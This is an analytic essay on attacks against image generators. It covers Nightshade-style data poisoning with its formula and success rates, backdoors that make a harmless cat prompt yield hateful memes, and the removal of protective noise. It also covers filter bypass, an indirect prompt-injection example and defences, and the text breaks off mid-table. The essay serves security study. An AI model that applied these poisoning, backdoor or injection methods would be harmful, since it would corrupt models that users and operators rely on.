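Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that an attacker doesn't need millions of poisoned pictures to corrupt an image generator trained on hundreds of millions, because only a small share of the training pictures relate to most concepts. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns they examined were each linked to less than 0.04% of the pictures. An attacker who wants to corrupt the word "dog" competes only with pictures of dogs and related things.

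The simplest method is to mislabel pictures, but a developer can find these by checking whether picture and caption match. Nightshade keeps the caption correct and changes the picture slightly. The attacker takes a real photograph of a dog, x, and a typical generated picture of a cat, xᵃ, and looks for a small change δ that gives

min D(F(x + δ), F(xᵃ)), subject to ‖δ‖ < p.

F stands for the features that a generator's image encoder extracts from a picture, D for the distance between two sets of features, and p for the limit on how visible the change may be. The altered picture still looks like a dog to a person, but its features resemble those of a cat, so a generator trained on such pictures learns to connect "dog" with cats.

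Shan and colleagues tested this on 91 objects and 30 art styles. They trained one model from scratch on a million pairs of pictures and captions, and updated three existing models with 100,000 new pairs each. To measure success, they generated 1,000 pictures per concept and counted those that a CLIP classifier assigned to a different concept. Unpoisoned models failed this test less than 8% of the time. With 200 poisoned pictures per concept, the failure rates were:

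| Model | Training | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | From scratch | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Update | 87% |
| SDXL | Update | 91% |
| DeepFloyd | Update | 90% |

Fifty poisoned pictures were enough to reach rates of 70% to 80%. Mislabelled pictures were much less efficient, and it took 750 of them to reach a rate of 85% on the three existing models. The attack still produced failure rates of at least 72% when the attacker prepared the pictures with a different model from the one under attack.

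These results do not fully support the abstract's claim that fewer than 100 pictures can "completely control" a prompt's output in SDXL. The small number of pictures needed also depends on the set-up. The three existing models were originally trained on an average of 986,000 clean pictures per concept. At the same frequency, an update of 100,000 pictures would contain only about 160 per concept, so 100 poisoned pictures would be a large share of the new pictures of that concept.

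For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures of related concepts, averaging 2% of that number. If the same proportion applied to 986,000 clean pictures, an attacker would need almost 20,000 poisoned ones. A large group of artists could supply that many, but a single person would find it hard.

Unlike the prompt attacks, Nightshade's data poisoning also reduced the visual quality of pictures that still showed the right object. For example, one dog counted as correct had six legs. In a user study, the usability of such pictures fell to 40% with 25 poisoned training pictures and to 20% with 50.

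### Damage to related concepts

Shan and colleagues found that poisoning one concept also damages neighbouring concepts, so replacing "dog" with "big puppy" in prompts wouldn't help a developer who learned that "dog" was corrupted. They measured how far other concepts lay from the poisoned one in the text encoder's vector space, and how often SDXL failed to draw them after the poisoning.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Failure rate, 100 poisoned pictures | Failure rate, 300 poisoned pictures |
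|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The last row shows no measurable damage, since unpoisoned models fail about as often. Adding more poisoned pictures mainly increases the damage to concepts at intermediate distances. Tripling their number raised the failure rate by 12 percentage points for the targeted concept and by 33 points for concepts at a distance of 6 to 9.

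Distance between words doesn't explain all of the spread. Poisoning "fantasy art" also changed pictures requested in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter, although the prompt didn't mention fantasy. Van Gogh's style was unaffected.

Attacks on many unrelated concepts can ruin the whole model. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL with 100 pictures each, the average CLIP score for general prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24 and FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6. With 500 concepts, the values were 0.21 and 47.4, close to those of a program that outputs random noise (0.20 and 49.4).

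However, these attacks need 25,000 poisoned pictures to target 250 concepts. If the update again contained 100,000 clean pairs, one in five training pictures was poisoned. Shan and colleagues cite the same share, 20%, as the amount that earlier indiscriminate attacks on image classifiers required.

### How long Nightshade's damage lasts

Further training on clean pictures does not easily repair a poisoned model. Shan and colleagues took a Stable Diffusion 2 model poisoned with 500 pictures and trained it on 200,000 additional clean ones, but the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. They see few options for the developer other than going back to an earlier version.

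Whether poisoned pictures get into the training data is less certain. In the original tests, a filter that compared pictures with their captions caught 89% of the mislabelled pictures but only 47% of Nightshade's. At that rate, 159 of 300 poisoned pictures stay in the data, which is enough for the attack to work.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did far better in *LightShed* by training a detector on the patterns that Nightshade leaves. Anyone can download the tool, so they could produce as many poisoned examples as they needed. The detector recognised 99.98% of Nightshade's pictures and flagged no clean ones. If a developer's filter achieved this rate, an attacker would have to get about 500,000 poisoned pictures into the collection for 100 to pass. The rate could be lower in practice, because real collections may contain resized or recompressed copies and newer versions of the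 tool could leave other patterns.

LightShed also removes the noise. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the program estimates the added pattern and subtracts it from the picture. Shan and colleagues had argued that Nightshade would protect even a detected picture, because a developer would discard it. LightShed weakens this argument because a developer can clean the picture instead of discarding it.

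Filters designed without knowledge of the poisoning tool still have trouble detecting small amounts of poison. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that one such filter missed the poisoned examples at all four tested poisoning rates below 5%. In Nightshade's update experiments, 100 poisoned pictures made up about 0.1% of the data. But *TraceGuard* tested the filter on a different poisoning method, so its results don't show how well the filter would work against Nightshade.

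### Forbidden pictures from harmless prompts

Poisoning can also make a model produce content its operator forbids. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, modified Stable Diffusion 2 so that the prompt "a photo of a cat" produced a hateful meme, in one case an antisemitic caricature. Because the prompt is harmless, this attack does not fit the usual definition of a successful bypass, which compares the picture with a forbidden request.

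The attacker needs much more control than Nightshade requires. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model and then passes it to a company that offers it to the public. The company might download it from a sharing platform or pay an outside firm to train it.

Checking the finished picture might not help either. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter classifies one of the four memes in the study, Pepe the Frog, as safe. Another classifier is over 90% accurate on several kinds of unsafe pictures but only 44% accurate on hateful memes, whose meaning often depends on their history.

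Wu and colleagues measured the effect by using BLIP, a model that represents pictures as vectors much as CLIP does, to calculate the average cosine similarity between the generated pictures and the meme. With 20 poisoned training pictures, the output closely resembled the meme in every case, and in some cases five were enough.

The similarity reached 81% for the antisemitic meme, though this is not the share of pictures that showed it. On the same scale, ordinary generated pictures of cats and trucks were about 60% similar to each other, so the useful range is narrower than it looks. With five poisoned pictures, the frog meme reached only 53%, and the output still included real cats. No people rated the pictures, so the study doesn't measure how offensive members of the targeted groups would find them.

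### Why the effect reaches other prompts

After Wu and colleagues poisoned the cat prompt, untargeted requests for a dog, an airplane and a truck also produced pictures resembling the meme.

They explain this by the similarity of the concepts as the generator draws them. To measure it, they had the original, unpoisoned model generate 100 pictures for each of two prompts, and averaged the similarity over all pairs:

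S(q, t) = (1/100²) Σᵢⱼ cos(vᵢ, wⱼ),

where the vᵢ are the BLIP vectors of the pictures from prompt q and the wⱼ those from prompt t. People would say that cats and trucks have little in common, but even this pair, the least similar to each other in the cat experiment, scored 60.49%. The higher the similarity between a prompt and the poisoned one, the more its pictures resembled the meme. This held for all four memes, with either "cat" or "dog" as the poisoned concept. Each comparison included only three other concepts, though, so it supports the general direction better than any exact relationship.

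Ordinary performance suffered too. Wu and colleagues generated pictures from 2,000 MS-COCO captions. Poisoning with 20 copies of the antisemitic meme and its variants raised FID from 40.4 to 91.9. (The starting value is much higher than Nightshade's 15.0, but FID depends on which pictures are compared and how many, so the two studies' values are not comparable.)

This kind of spread helps Nightshade because it damages more of the model and prevents users from avoiding the problem by choosing another word. In Wu and colleagues' scenario, it can work against the attacker, who wants a company to deploy the model. A company that asks for a truck and gets a hateful meme will probably reject the model, and the targeted users would then never see the pictures.

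The spread of Nightshade's damage also has a drawback, because a developer who notices it can restore an earlier version of the model. But the tool is meant to make unauthorised training expensive, and a developer who has to discard an update has already paid to train it.

The effect reached further in Wu and colleagues' experiment, where even trucks were affected. The difference may come from the training data. Nightshade's pictures were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, which would have helped the model keep drawing unrelated objects correctly, while Wu and colleagues' basic attack didn't mix in clean pictures. They also measured distance using pictures rather than words, so the ranges in the two studies can't be compared directly.

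A company cannot count on the spread to expose every manipulated model. Once Wu and colleagues understood the cause, they reduced the side effects, lowering FID from 91.9 to 49.4, while the cat prompt still produced recognisable versions of the meme. Further training didn't reliably remove the effect either, although the test was weak because it used only ten pictures for an unrelated prompt. After that training, the poisoned model's output for the cat prompt was still more than 75% similar to the meme.

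### Noise that protects pictures

Artists worry about people who take 10 or 20 of their works, train a copy of Stable Diffusion on them and sell pictures in the same style. Photographers and private individuals may object to strangers editing their pictures with a generator. Protective noise is meant to prevent both. The owner publishes x + δ instead of the picture x, where δ is a pattern too faint to bother a viewer but strong enough to disturb the model.

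Protection tools disrupt different parts of the generator. Glaze and Mist target the image encoder, which compresses a picture into the grid of numbers that the denoising network works on. The encoder might turn a protected charcoal drawing into a grid that decodes to something like an oil painting, so the copyist's model learns the wrong style. Anti-DreamBooth, first made to prevent fake pictures of particular people, targets the denoising network and makes its noise estimates as wrong as possible.

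All of these tools degrade a model's output for the benefit of the pictures' owner. Glaze affects only a copy of a model trained mostly on protected pictures, while Nightshade is meant to change a shared model for everyone who uses it. The poisoning attack that Shan and colleagues built from Glaze's noise needed 800 pictures, about as many as plain mislabelling.

Artists and others had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge.

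### Whether the noise survives removal

Glaze's developers released it as a free program in March 2023. *Glaze* (2023) reported that smoothing the pixels did not remove the protection, but warned that the protection might not hold up against future methods. Glaze also could not protect an artist whose older, unprotected works were already online.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth with ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They processed 18 protected pictures per artist in several ways with standard tools, then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. Participants compared the resulting imitations with ones based on unprotected pictures, which they should have preferred if the protection worked. Hönig and colleagues conclude that a copyist can easily get round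 all three tools.

Glaze lost much of its effect when Hönig and colleagues used a common training program instead of the one Glaze's developers had used in their tests. The imitations improved considerably before anyone tried to remove the protective noise.

The participants were online workers rather than artists, who might have noticed flaws that laypeople miss. Hönig and colleagues tried to recruit artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools. The researchers argue that laypeople's opinions matter anyway, because laypeople buy art.

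Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the study. Updates can't help with pictures that somebody has already downloaded, because the noise in those copies is fixed and the copyist can wait for a better way to remove it.

LightShed works against Glaze as well as Nightshade. Its developers say they want to encourage better protection, and on the LightShed website they offer the code only on request and for research. This may delay people who want to copy the tool, but it doesn't prevent them from building a similar program from the published description.

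Tools against editing have the same problem. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested six of them on 2,100 edits of portraits, objects and animals. They cleaned each protected picture with a generator of a different design from the one the protection was built against, and then compared the edited result with an edit of the original. One measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

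PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / E),

where M is the largest possible pixel value and E the average squared difference between the two pictures. Cleaning raised it by 3 to 6 decibels, which means that E fell to between a half and a quarter of its previous value. FID fell by 50% to 70%. The edits came much closer to those of unprotected pictures, though some difference remained.

Zhao and colleagues explain that protective noise can be lost when a picture passes through a generator the noise wasn't designed for. The generator rebuilds the picture, and if the noise doesn't affect that generator, the rebuilt picture may no longer contain it. Any program can then edit the result. An image classifier doesn't alter the picture, so noise designed for one classifier remains even if it fails to fool another.

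This can happen unintentionally. Zhao and colleagues point out that their "attacker" may be an ordinary user whose editing software happens to use a different model. Their finding applies to existing tools. Future noise might work across more models, but an owner would have to design it without knowing which programs people will use later.

### Who counts as the attacker

Researchers use the word "attack" both for adding protective noise to images and for removing it. Shan and colleagues call Nightshade an attack when they describe how it works, and a defence for content owners when they discuss its purpose. Foerster and colleagues call removing the noise a "depoisoning attack". A developer who used the same program to clean a training set would call it a defence against poisoning.

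Shan and colleagues defend Nightshade on the grounds that the alternatives are weak. Artists can post a request on a website that their pictures not be collected, but developers can ignore it, and there is no reliable way to find out whether they have. Poisoned pictures harm only models trained on them, so a developer who respects the request has little to fear. On this view, the developer who takes the pictures without permission is the wrongdoer.

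Poisoning also harms people who use that developer's model but haven't taken anyone's work. Somebody who asks the model for a picture of a dog, for example, gets a cat. Glaze avoids most of this problem because it affects only models trained on the protected pictures.

People with no rights to defend can also use the method. Shan and colleagues made the poisoned pictures for their experiments from other people's photographs in LAION-5B, a public web collection. A competitor or a vandal could do the same, and the results would look no different from the poisoned pictures of an artist protecting her own work. Judging who is in the wrong requires knowing who owned the pictures, what the owner had permitted and what the model's developer did with them.

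## Which security category fits each attack

Security specialists were already using the terms integrity and availability when a group at the University of California, Berkeley, applied them to machine learning in 2006. The group was studying systems that sort inputs into harmful and harmless, such as spam filters. Much of the confusion over the labels arises because an image generator doesn't sort anything.

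### Two kinds of mistake in a spam filter

A spam filter can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a spam message it lets through, and a false positive is a legitimate message it blocks.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) defines the two attacks by the mistakes they cause. An integrity attack causes false negatives, while an availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes "effectively unusable".

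Four years later, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) redefined an availability attack as one that causes denial of service, usually through false positives. The paper also linked each term to a goal of the defender. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching what the system protects, and the availability goal is to keep them from interfering with the system's normal operation.

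The same attack can fall into different categories under the two definitions. Suppose a filter handles 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones, and an attack makes it pass 250 of the spam messages and block 250 of the legitimate ones. By the 2006 definition, this is an availability attack, because nobody can rely on a filter that is wrong half the time. By the 2010 definition, it violates both integrity, by getting spam through, and availability, by blocking legitimate messages.

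A spammer who replaces typical spam words with less common synonyms carries out an integrity attack. An availability attack takes more effort. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues carried out one against SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in a user's past spam and legitimate mail. The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. Once the filter has trained on these emails as spam, those words count against legitimate messages.

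Nelson and colleagues could make the email filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages, or about 100 emails out of 10,000. In a narrower version, the attacker guesses some of the words in one expected email and gets only that email blocked.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes two motives for making a spam filter block legitimate mail. A dishonest business owner might want to stop a competitor from receiving orders, or a spammer might hope that users will get tired of losing mail and switch the filter off, letting the spam through. In the second case, the attacker uses an availability attack to get the result of an integrity attack, so the type of mistake the filter makes doesn't reveal what the attacker wants.

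Huang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier papers, also added privacy as a third category. They list the 2006 definition of availability but, a few lines later, describe the attack only in terms of false positives. The term's meaning was therefore unsettled even within one research group.

### Applying the definitions to an image service

The safety filters around an image generator are classifiers, so the Berkeley definitions apply to them directly. A forbidden request that gets through is a false negative, and causing one is an integrity attack. A harmless request that the filter blocks is a false positive, and causing many of them is an availability attack. This best explains why filter bypass was classified as an integrity attack.

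In 2006, Barreno and colleagues also separated an attack, which targets the classifier, from an intrusion, which targets the computer system behind it. In an image service, the attacker deceives the filter to reach the generator. "Integrity" in this sense describes the filter's decisions and doesn't imply that anyone has altered the generator or the picture.

Bypassing an image filter also involves the same tradeoff as evading a spam filter. Barreno and colleagues point out that a heavily disguised spam message may sell less, which limits how far the spammer can change it. Rewording a forbidden request to pass the image filter can likewise remove the content the attacker wanted.

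The generator outputs a picture rather than a classification, so it has no false positives or false negatives. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues restricted their analysis to systems with two classes and left others to future work, because extending it was "not straightforward". Their definitions therefore don't cover a picture of a lawn that lacks the requested ball, and calling it an availability failure is an analogy.

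The 2006 paper gives the analogy some support. The defender's availability goal is to prevent interference with normal operation, and drawing the wrong thing is a form of interference. The paper also allows for a targeted availability attack, which makes the system unusable for one person or service. A user whose prompts always produce the wrong picture could be in that position even if the generator works well for everyone else.

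The definitions also don't cover restrictions that a developer builds into the generator. If the developer has changed the model's parameters so that it draws harmless pictures, there is no classifier that could make a mistake when an attacker gets a forbidden one.

### NIST's category for misuse

NIST, the US standards institute, published a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks in March 2025. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from generative AI. For generative AI, they sort attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve. Apart from attacks on privacy, the categories are:

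- Availability: the attacker tries to "disrupt the ability of other users or processes" to get timely and consistent access to the system's outputs or functions.
- Integrity: the attacker makes the system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that serves the attacker's purpose.
- Misuse: the attacker tries to "circumvent technical restrictions" that the system's owner has placed on its use.

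Filter bypass closely matches the definition of misuse. The category also covers attacks on restrictions inside the model, because Vassilev and colleagues count safety training as a restriction an attacker may try to bypass.

Vassilev and colleagues put jailbreaks under misuse, though a bypass could arguably also meet the integrity definition, since the system does something its owner didn't intend and the attacker gets the desired picture. Their example of users violating integrity through their own prompts is an AI agent that an attacker manipulates into misusing its tools, for instance by running the attacker's database commands.

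The previous edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), already had a fourth category, called abuse. (NIST labels this edition 2023 but published it in January 2024.) In abuse, an attacker repurposes a system for their own objectives, for example to create media that incite violence. This edition classed jailbreaks as abuse, so NIST had moved filter bypass out of integrity before it introduced the word "misuse".

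The change of definition matters for generators without an effective filter. Someone who asks such a generator for a picture inciting violence and gets it commits abuse under the 2023 edition, but not misuse under the 2025 edition, because there was no technical restriction to get round. Many requests to the original Stable Diffusion would have been in this position, because its filter didn't check for violence. The newer definition is easier to apply, since it is simpler to establish that a filter existed than what a general-purpose generator was intended for.

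### Why a wrong picture resembles an integrity violation

NIST's closest category to a degradation attack is evasion. In an evasion attack on a classifier, the attacker changes an input so slightly that a person still recognises it but the classifier gets it wrong. For example, stickers on a stop sign can make a classifier misread it. An attacker who misspells a prompt but keeps it readable to people uses the same method.

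Both NIST editions list evasion under integrity. The 2023 edition also includes untargeted evasion, in which the attacker accepts any wrong answer, so a degradation attack doesn't need a particular result to fit the category.

NIST doesn't explicitly say which category fits an attack that spoils the picture. The 2023 edition lists evasion among the attacks that also apply to generative AI, while the index of the 2025 edition lists it only for predictive AI. Still, the definitions suggest integrity, because the user gets a picture promptly but an attacker has spoiled it.

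Based on these classifications, degradation fits best under integrity and filter bypass belongs under misuse, whereas the two-way label puts degradation under availability and filter bypass under integrity.

### The terms image researchers use

Researchers who attack image generators often use terms other than "availability" and "integrity". Gao and colleagues said in their title that they were evaluating "robustness", and Zhuang and colleagues called their method an "adversarial attack".

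Zhang and colleagues organise their survey around robustness and safety. A robust model produces pictures with a consistent meaning from the varied prompts of real users, and a safe one can't be misused to create malicious pictures. They classify the attacks studied by Gao, Zhuang, Du and their colleagues as untargeted attacks, which expose weaknesses in robustness. Targeted attacks get malicious pictures past safeguards and expose weaknesses in safety.

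Li and colleagues make a similar division for video generators, separating attacks that make the output disagree with the prompt from those that bypass safety mechanisms. Both divisions follow the same boundary as the labels "availability" and "integrity", but neither depends on what those terms mean in computer security. The labels restate the division in security terms that are not very accurate.

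### Eight cases

The table applies the 2025 NIST definitions to the main attacks and to two others that can make an image service unavailable in the strict sense.

| Case | Best category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody tampers with a prompt and the picture is wrong in any way | Integrity | The user gets a picture on time, but it doesn't show what they asked for |
| An attacker erases one chosen object | Integrity | The output follows the attacker's wishes and otherwise looks normal |
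| A user makes an accidental typo | None | Nobody attacks the system |
| An attacker poisons one concept | Integrity | Requests for other things still work |
| A backdoor produces a chosen picture | Integrity, or misuse if the trigger unlocks forbidden content | The attacker decides what the trigger does |
| A user bypasses the safety filter | Misuse | The user gets round the owner's restrictions and receives the picture they wanted |
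| An attacker causes harmless requests to be refused | Availability | Legitimate users get no picture |
| An attacker uses up the computing time | Availability | Other users have to wait or get nothing |

The accidental typo is the simplest case. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that occur without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy, so a generator that can't handle the typo "grsas" has a reliability problem, even if the picture is as wrong as one an attacker has spoiled. The survey's term "robustness" is more useful here because it covers both accidental and deliberate failures.

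Poisoning is harder to classify because the category depends on how many inputs it affects. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning an availability attack if it degrades a model on all inputs, and an integrity attack if it affects a small chosen set or an entire subgroup. By this standard, replacing dogs with cats violates integrity. When Shan and colleagues used Nightshade to poison 500 concepts at once, the model performed about as badly as a program that outputs random noise, which is an availability failure. The two attacks differ only in the number of concepts poisoned.

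This difference also affects what a developer should look for. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability poisoning usually shows up as a sharp drop in a model's standard performance measures. But corrupting one concept among thousands may barely change an average over general prompts, so a developer who classed all poisoning of image generators as availability attacks might rely on a test that misses the more limited ones.

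An attack's technique alone doesn't determine its category. A backdoor that makes a model draw a particular meme instead of a cat violates integrity. But Vassilev and colleagues also describe backdoors in which a trigger word works as a universal jailbreak, and planting one of those enables misuse. They list prompt injection, which inserts instructions into a model's input, under all four of their categories.

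### Causing refusals

An induced refusal happens when an attacker gets the system to reject somebody's harmless request. The term doesn't cover cases where the filter wrongly refuses such a request without an attacker's involvement.

The easiest way to make the filter block a harmless request is to tamper with the prompt. If the filter uses a list of forbidden words, an attacker who can add text to a request for a birthday cake needs to add only one word from the list. This takes much less skill than finding five characters that mislead the text encoder.

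An operator that retrains its filter on past requests could face an attack like the one on SpamBayes. If an attacker got ordinary words such as "beach" or "child" into enough training examples labelled as forbidden, the filter might start to block holiday pictures. A language model that checks prompts may be harder to mislead this way because it uses the whole sentence, whereas SpamBayes scored words separately.

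Poisoning the generator could also lead to refusals. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a request for a cat produced a hateful meme. If the operator's image check detected the meme, it would block the picture, and users could no longer get pictures of cats. The attack would then violate availability, whereas without the image check it would violate integrity.

Barreno and colleagues also describe an attack on systems that block network intruders. The attacker sends malicious traffic that appears to come from an innocent computer, and the system blocks that computer. An image service that suspends accounts for repeated forbidden requests would have a similar weakness if an attacker could send requests from someone else's account.

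These examples apply attacks known from other systems, and they don't show how often anyone could cause refusals on a real image service. The main experiments on image generators measured what the pictures showed, so they provide no success rates for causing refusals.

### Using up the computing time

NIST uses the term "energy-latency attack" for inputs that make a neural network use more time or energy. It lists increased computation among the availability attacks on generative AI. The risk to an image generator from these attacks depends on the generator's design.

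An attacker can't make Stable Diffusion run much longer by changing the wording of the prompt. A picture made with 250 denoising steps and classifier-free guidance needs 500 noise estimates, whether the prompt describes a ball or an entire city.

Settings make a much larger difference. Doubling each side of a picture from 256 to 512 pixels increases the grid from 1,024 to 4,096 locations, so each step takes roughly four times as much computation or more. Running more steps or generating more pictures also adds computation. But an operator can limit these settings, which makes this kind of attack easier to contain than one that depends on wording.

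Systems that use a language model to rewrite or interpret the prompt may be more exposed to attacks that slow them down. A language model takes longer when it reads or writes more text, so an unusual request could in principle greatly slow that stage. Limiting the length of the text would reduce this risk.

The attacker may not need unusual requests. Suppose a service can generate 100 pictures a minute and normally receives 90 requests. If an attacker adds 30 more each minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new user waits 12 minutes. Every picture is correct when it arrives, so a CLIP score would show no damage.

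Safety checks add to the computing load. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2010 that an attacker could delay a mail system by sending many emails with images, because image filters take longer to run than text filters. In an image service, a request that fails the prompt check uses relatively little computation. A request that passes it but fails the image check uses as much as a successful one, and the operator has nothing to deliver.

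### Attackers and victims

Since people who spoil only their own pictures attack nobody, a degradation attack needs somebody between the user and the generator.

Li and colleagues observe that prompts often pass through third-party services, where others can manipulate them. A tool that suggests or completes prompts could add a harmful word, and a user who doesn't see the final text would have no reason to suspect it. Someone could also publish flawed prompts on a website for others to copy.

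Newer systems can also be attacked through indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker changes a document that the system will read while it works. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to illustrate a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to leave out a company's logo. The assistant might then omit the logo even though the user's request contained no errors.

An attacker with this much access often has simpler options. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2010 that attackers who couldn't influence a learning system's training rarely attacked its availability, and suspected that such attackers had better ways to deny service. Somebody who controls an app between the user and the generator could delete the prompt. Subtly changing the wording makes sense mainly when the attacker wants the user to accept a wrong picture, or can only suggest changes that the user must approve.

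That makes degradation even more like an integrity attack. A user may use a sharp, plausible picture with a missing object, whereas getting no picture would show that something had gone wrong. Vassilev and colleagues similarly argue for taking integrity violations seriously because attackers can exploit the trust people place in these systems.

In a filter bypass, the user is normally the attacker. They get what they asked for, and the harm falls on others, such as a person shown in a fake picture or the operator whose rules the user broke. NIST likewise assumes that the attacker in a direct prompting attack, a category that includes jailbreaks, is the system's main user.

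In some cases, the user could be the victim of a filter bypass. Li and colleagues warn that autocomplete plugins could produce natural-looking prompts that get past content moderation and lead to harmful output. A user might accept such a suggestion without knowing its effect. The filter would fail in the same way as in an ordinary bypass, but blocking the user's account would punish the victim instead of the attacker.

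People who run an open model on their own computers may train it further to remove the developer's restrictions, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. Whether this counts as misuse under the NIST definition depends on whether the "owner" is the developer who imposed the restrictions or the person who runs the copy.

With protective noise, who counts as the attacker depends on one's point of view. In the 2023 edition of the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues take the picture owner's view, listing "immunizing" pictures against malicious editing as a way to reduce risk.

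### Whether to keep the two-way label

The best argument for calling degradation an availability attack is that a wrong picture can waste the user's time. Suppose 14 out of 15 pictures show the ball when the prompt is spelled correctly, and 2 out of 15 after somebody has tampered with it. The user needs an average of 1.07 attempts (15/14) to get one good picture in the first case and 7.5 (15/2) in the second. For a user who keeps trying, the attack has made the service about seven times slower. If no attempt succeeds, the service is unavailable for that request.

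The two-way label also makes sense if attacks are classified by the attacker's motive. According to an article on data poisoning from the technology publisher O'Reilly, forcing a false prediction for the attacker's own benefit is sometimes called an integrity violation, while forcing one to hurt others is sometimes called an availability violation. For example, manipulating a lending model to get a large loan would violate integrity, and manipulating it to deny loans to other people would violate availability. By this distinction, a filter bypass is an integrity attack because it gives the attacker a picture they want, and a degradation attack is an availability attack because it deprives somebody else of one.

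Both arguments work only in some cases. The calculation assumes that the user notices the missing ball and tries again, but degradation is most dangerous when nobody notices. The motive is often impossible to tell from the picture, and it can be mixed. A company that had a rival's product erased from other people's pictures would both benefit itself and hurt others.

The case for replacing the label is stronger. An operator who looked up "availability" in the NIST taxonomy would find measures against delays and disruption, which do little when a picture arrives on time but is missing the ball. Using the term for wrong pictures also leaves no separate name for refusals and overload, which it describes best. A reader told that filter bypass violates integrity may assume that somebody has altered the model or its output, even though the picture is exactly what the attacker requested.

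"Degradation attack" and "filter bypass" avoid these problems because they describe what happens without depending on any one taxonomy, but they still leave gaps. For example, when a harmless request for a cat produces a hateful meme, the result is both a failure to follow the prompt and a safety failure. In such a case, stating who changed what, which users are affected and what they receive is more informative than choosing one label.

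## Defences, and how protecting one property can cost the other

An operator has to defend the same system against both kinds of attack. A defence against degradation helps the generator produce the right picture from a damaged prompt, while a defence against filter bypass stops it from producing what some prompts describe. Most research has gone into stopping forbidden pictures, and in their 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues called robustness to prompts with small errors "underexplored".

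### Correcting or rewriting the prompt

A spelling corrector replaces words it doesn't recognise in the prompt, then passes the result to the generator. It leaves the generator unchanged and needs far less computation than drawing a picture.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested three common tools that correct prompts before they reach a text-to-image model. Autocorrect and Pyspellchecker correct spelling, while Gramformer also corrects grammar. The team used ProTIP to estimate what share of random misspellings remained harmless with each tool. All three could raise this share for an example prompt. Autocorrect did best, both on that prompt and across 36 prompts.

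A dictionary check can turn "rde" back into "red", but it accepts Gao and colleagues' "read" because that is a real word. It may also change an unusual name that the user spelled correctly. If an attacker has appended five meaningless characters, replacing them with a real word still leaves an unwanted word in the prompt.

Correctors can help people who make ordinary typos, but they do much worse against an attacker who searches for their weaknesses. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) tested a corrector that protected a text classifier. In earlier tests, attackers had followed five rules, such as never editing the same word twice. Without these rules, the attack succeeded every time, though the exact rate may not apply to image generators.

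A language model could also catch real-word errors such as "read". *PromptEnhancer* (2025) presents a language model that reasons through a prompt and writes a more detailed version for any existing generator. It was trained with another model's feedback on 24 aspects of how well pictures match a request. The rewriter significantly improved the match between prompts and pictures, but it was designed to make complex requests easier to follow, so this result doesn't show that it can repair misspellings.

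Other systems rewrite the prompt after checking the picture. In *Test-time Prompt Refinement for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), GPT-4o examines a picture from DALL·E 3, revises the prompt to correct what went wrong, and repeats this for three rounds. One example starts with a request for "Hello World" in fireworks above the New York skyline, and a later version of the prompt excludes unrelated objects such as planets. This method checks the actual picture, but the system has to generate four pictures instead of one and run GPT-4o three times.

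### Training the generator on errors

Abad Rocamora and colleagues retrained CLIP's text encoder so that a misspelled caption would get nearly the same embedding as the correct one. Their method, LEAF, solves

min over θ of Σᵢ max over S′ᵢ of ‖f₀(Sᵢ) − f_θ(S′ᵢ)‖²,

where f₀ is the original encoder, f_θ the encoder in training, Sᵢ a correct caption and S′ᵢ a version with one character edited. Training repeats three steps:

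1. The program tries a space at 50 random positions in the caption and keeps the position where it disturbs the embedding most.
2. It tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the most disruptive one.
3. It adjusts the encoder to bring the misspelled caption's embedding closer to the original encoder's embedding of the correct caption.

Because the original encoder supplies the training target, developers can put the new encoder into an existing generator without retraining the rest. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained on 80,000 captions 30 times over, using only one graphics processor. With a small version of CLIP, finding the misspellings for 128 captions took 3.23 seconds. At that speed, finding them for the full training run would take about 17 hours, and longer with larger encoders.

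The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary MS-COCO captions. The attacker searched for damaging edits against whichever encoder the generator was using. The last two columns give the share of pictures that Stable Diffusion's safety filter flagged.

| Characters edited | CLIP score × 100, original encoder | CLIP score × 100, LEAF encoder | Flagged, original encoder | Flagged, LEAF encoder |
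|---|---|---|---|---|
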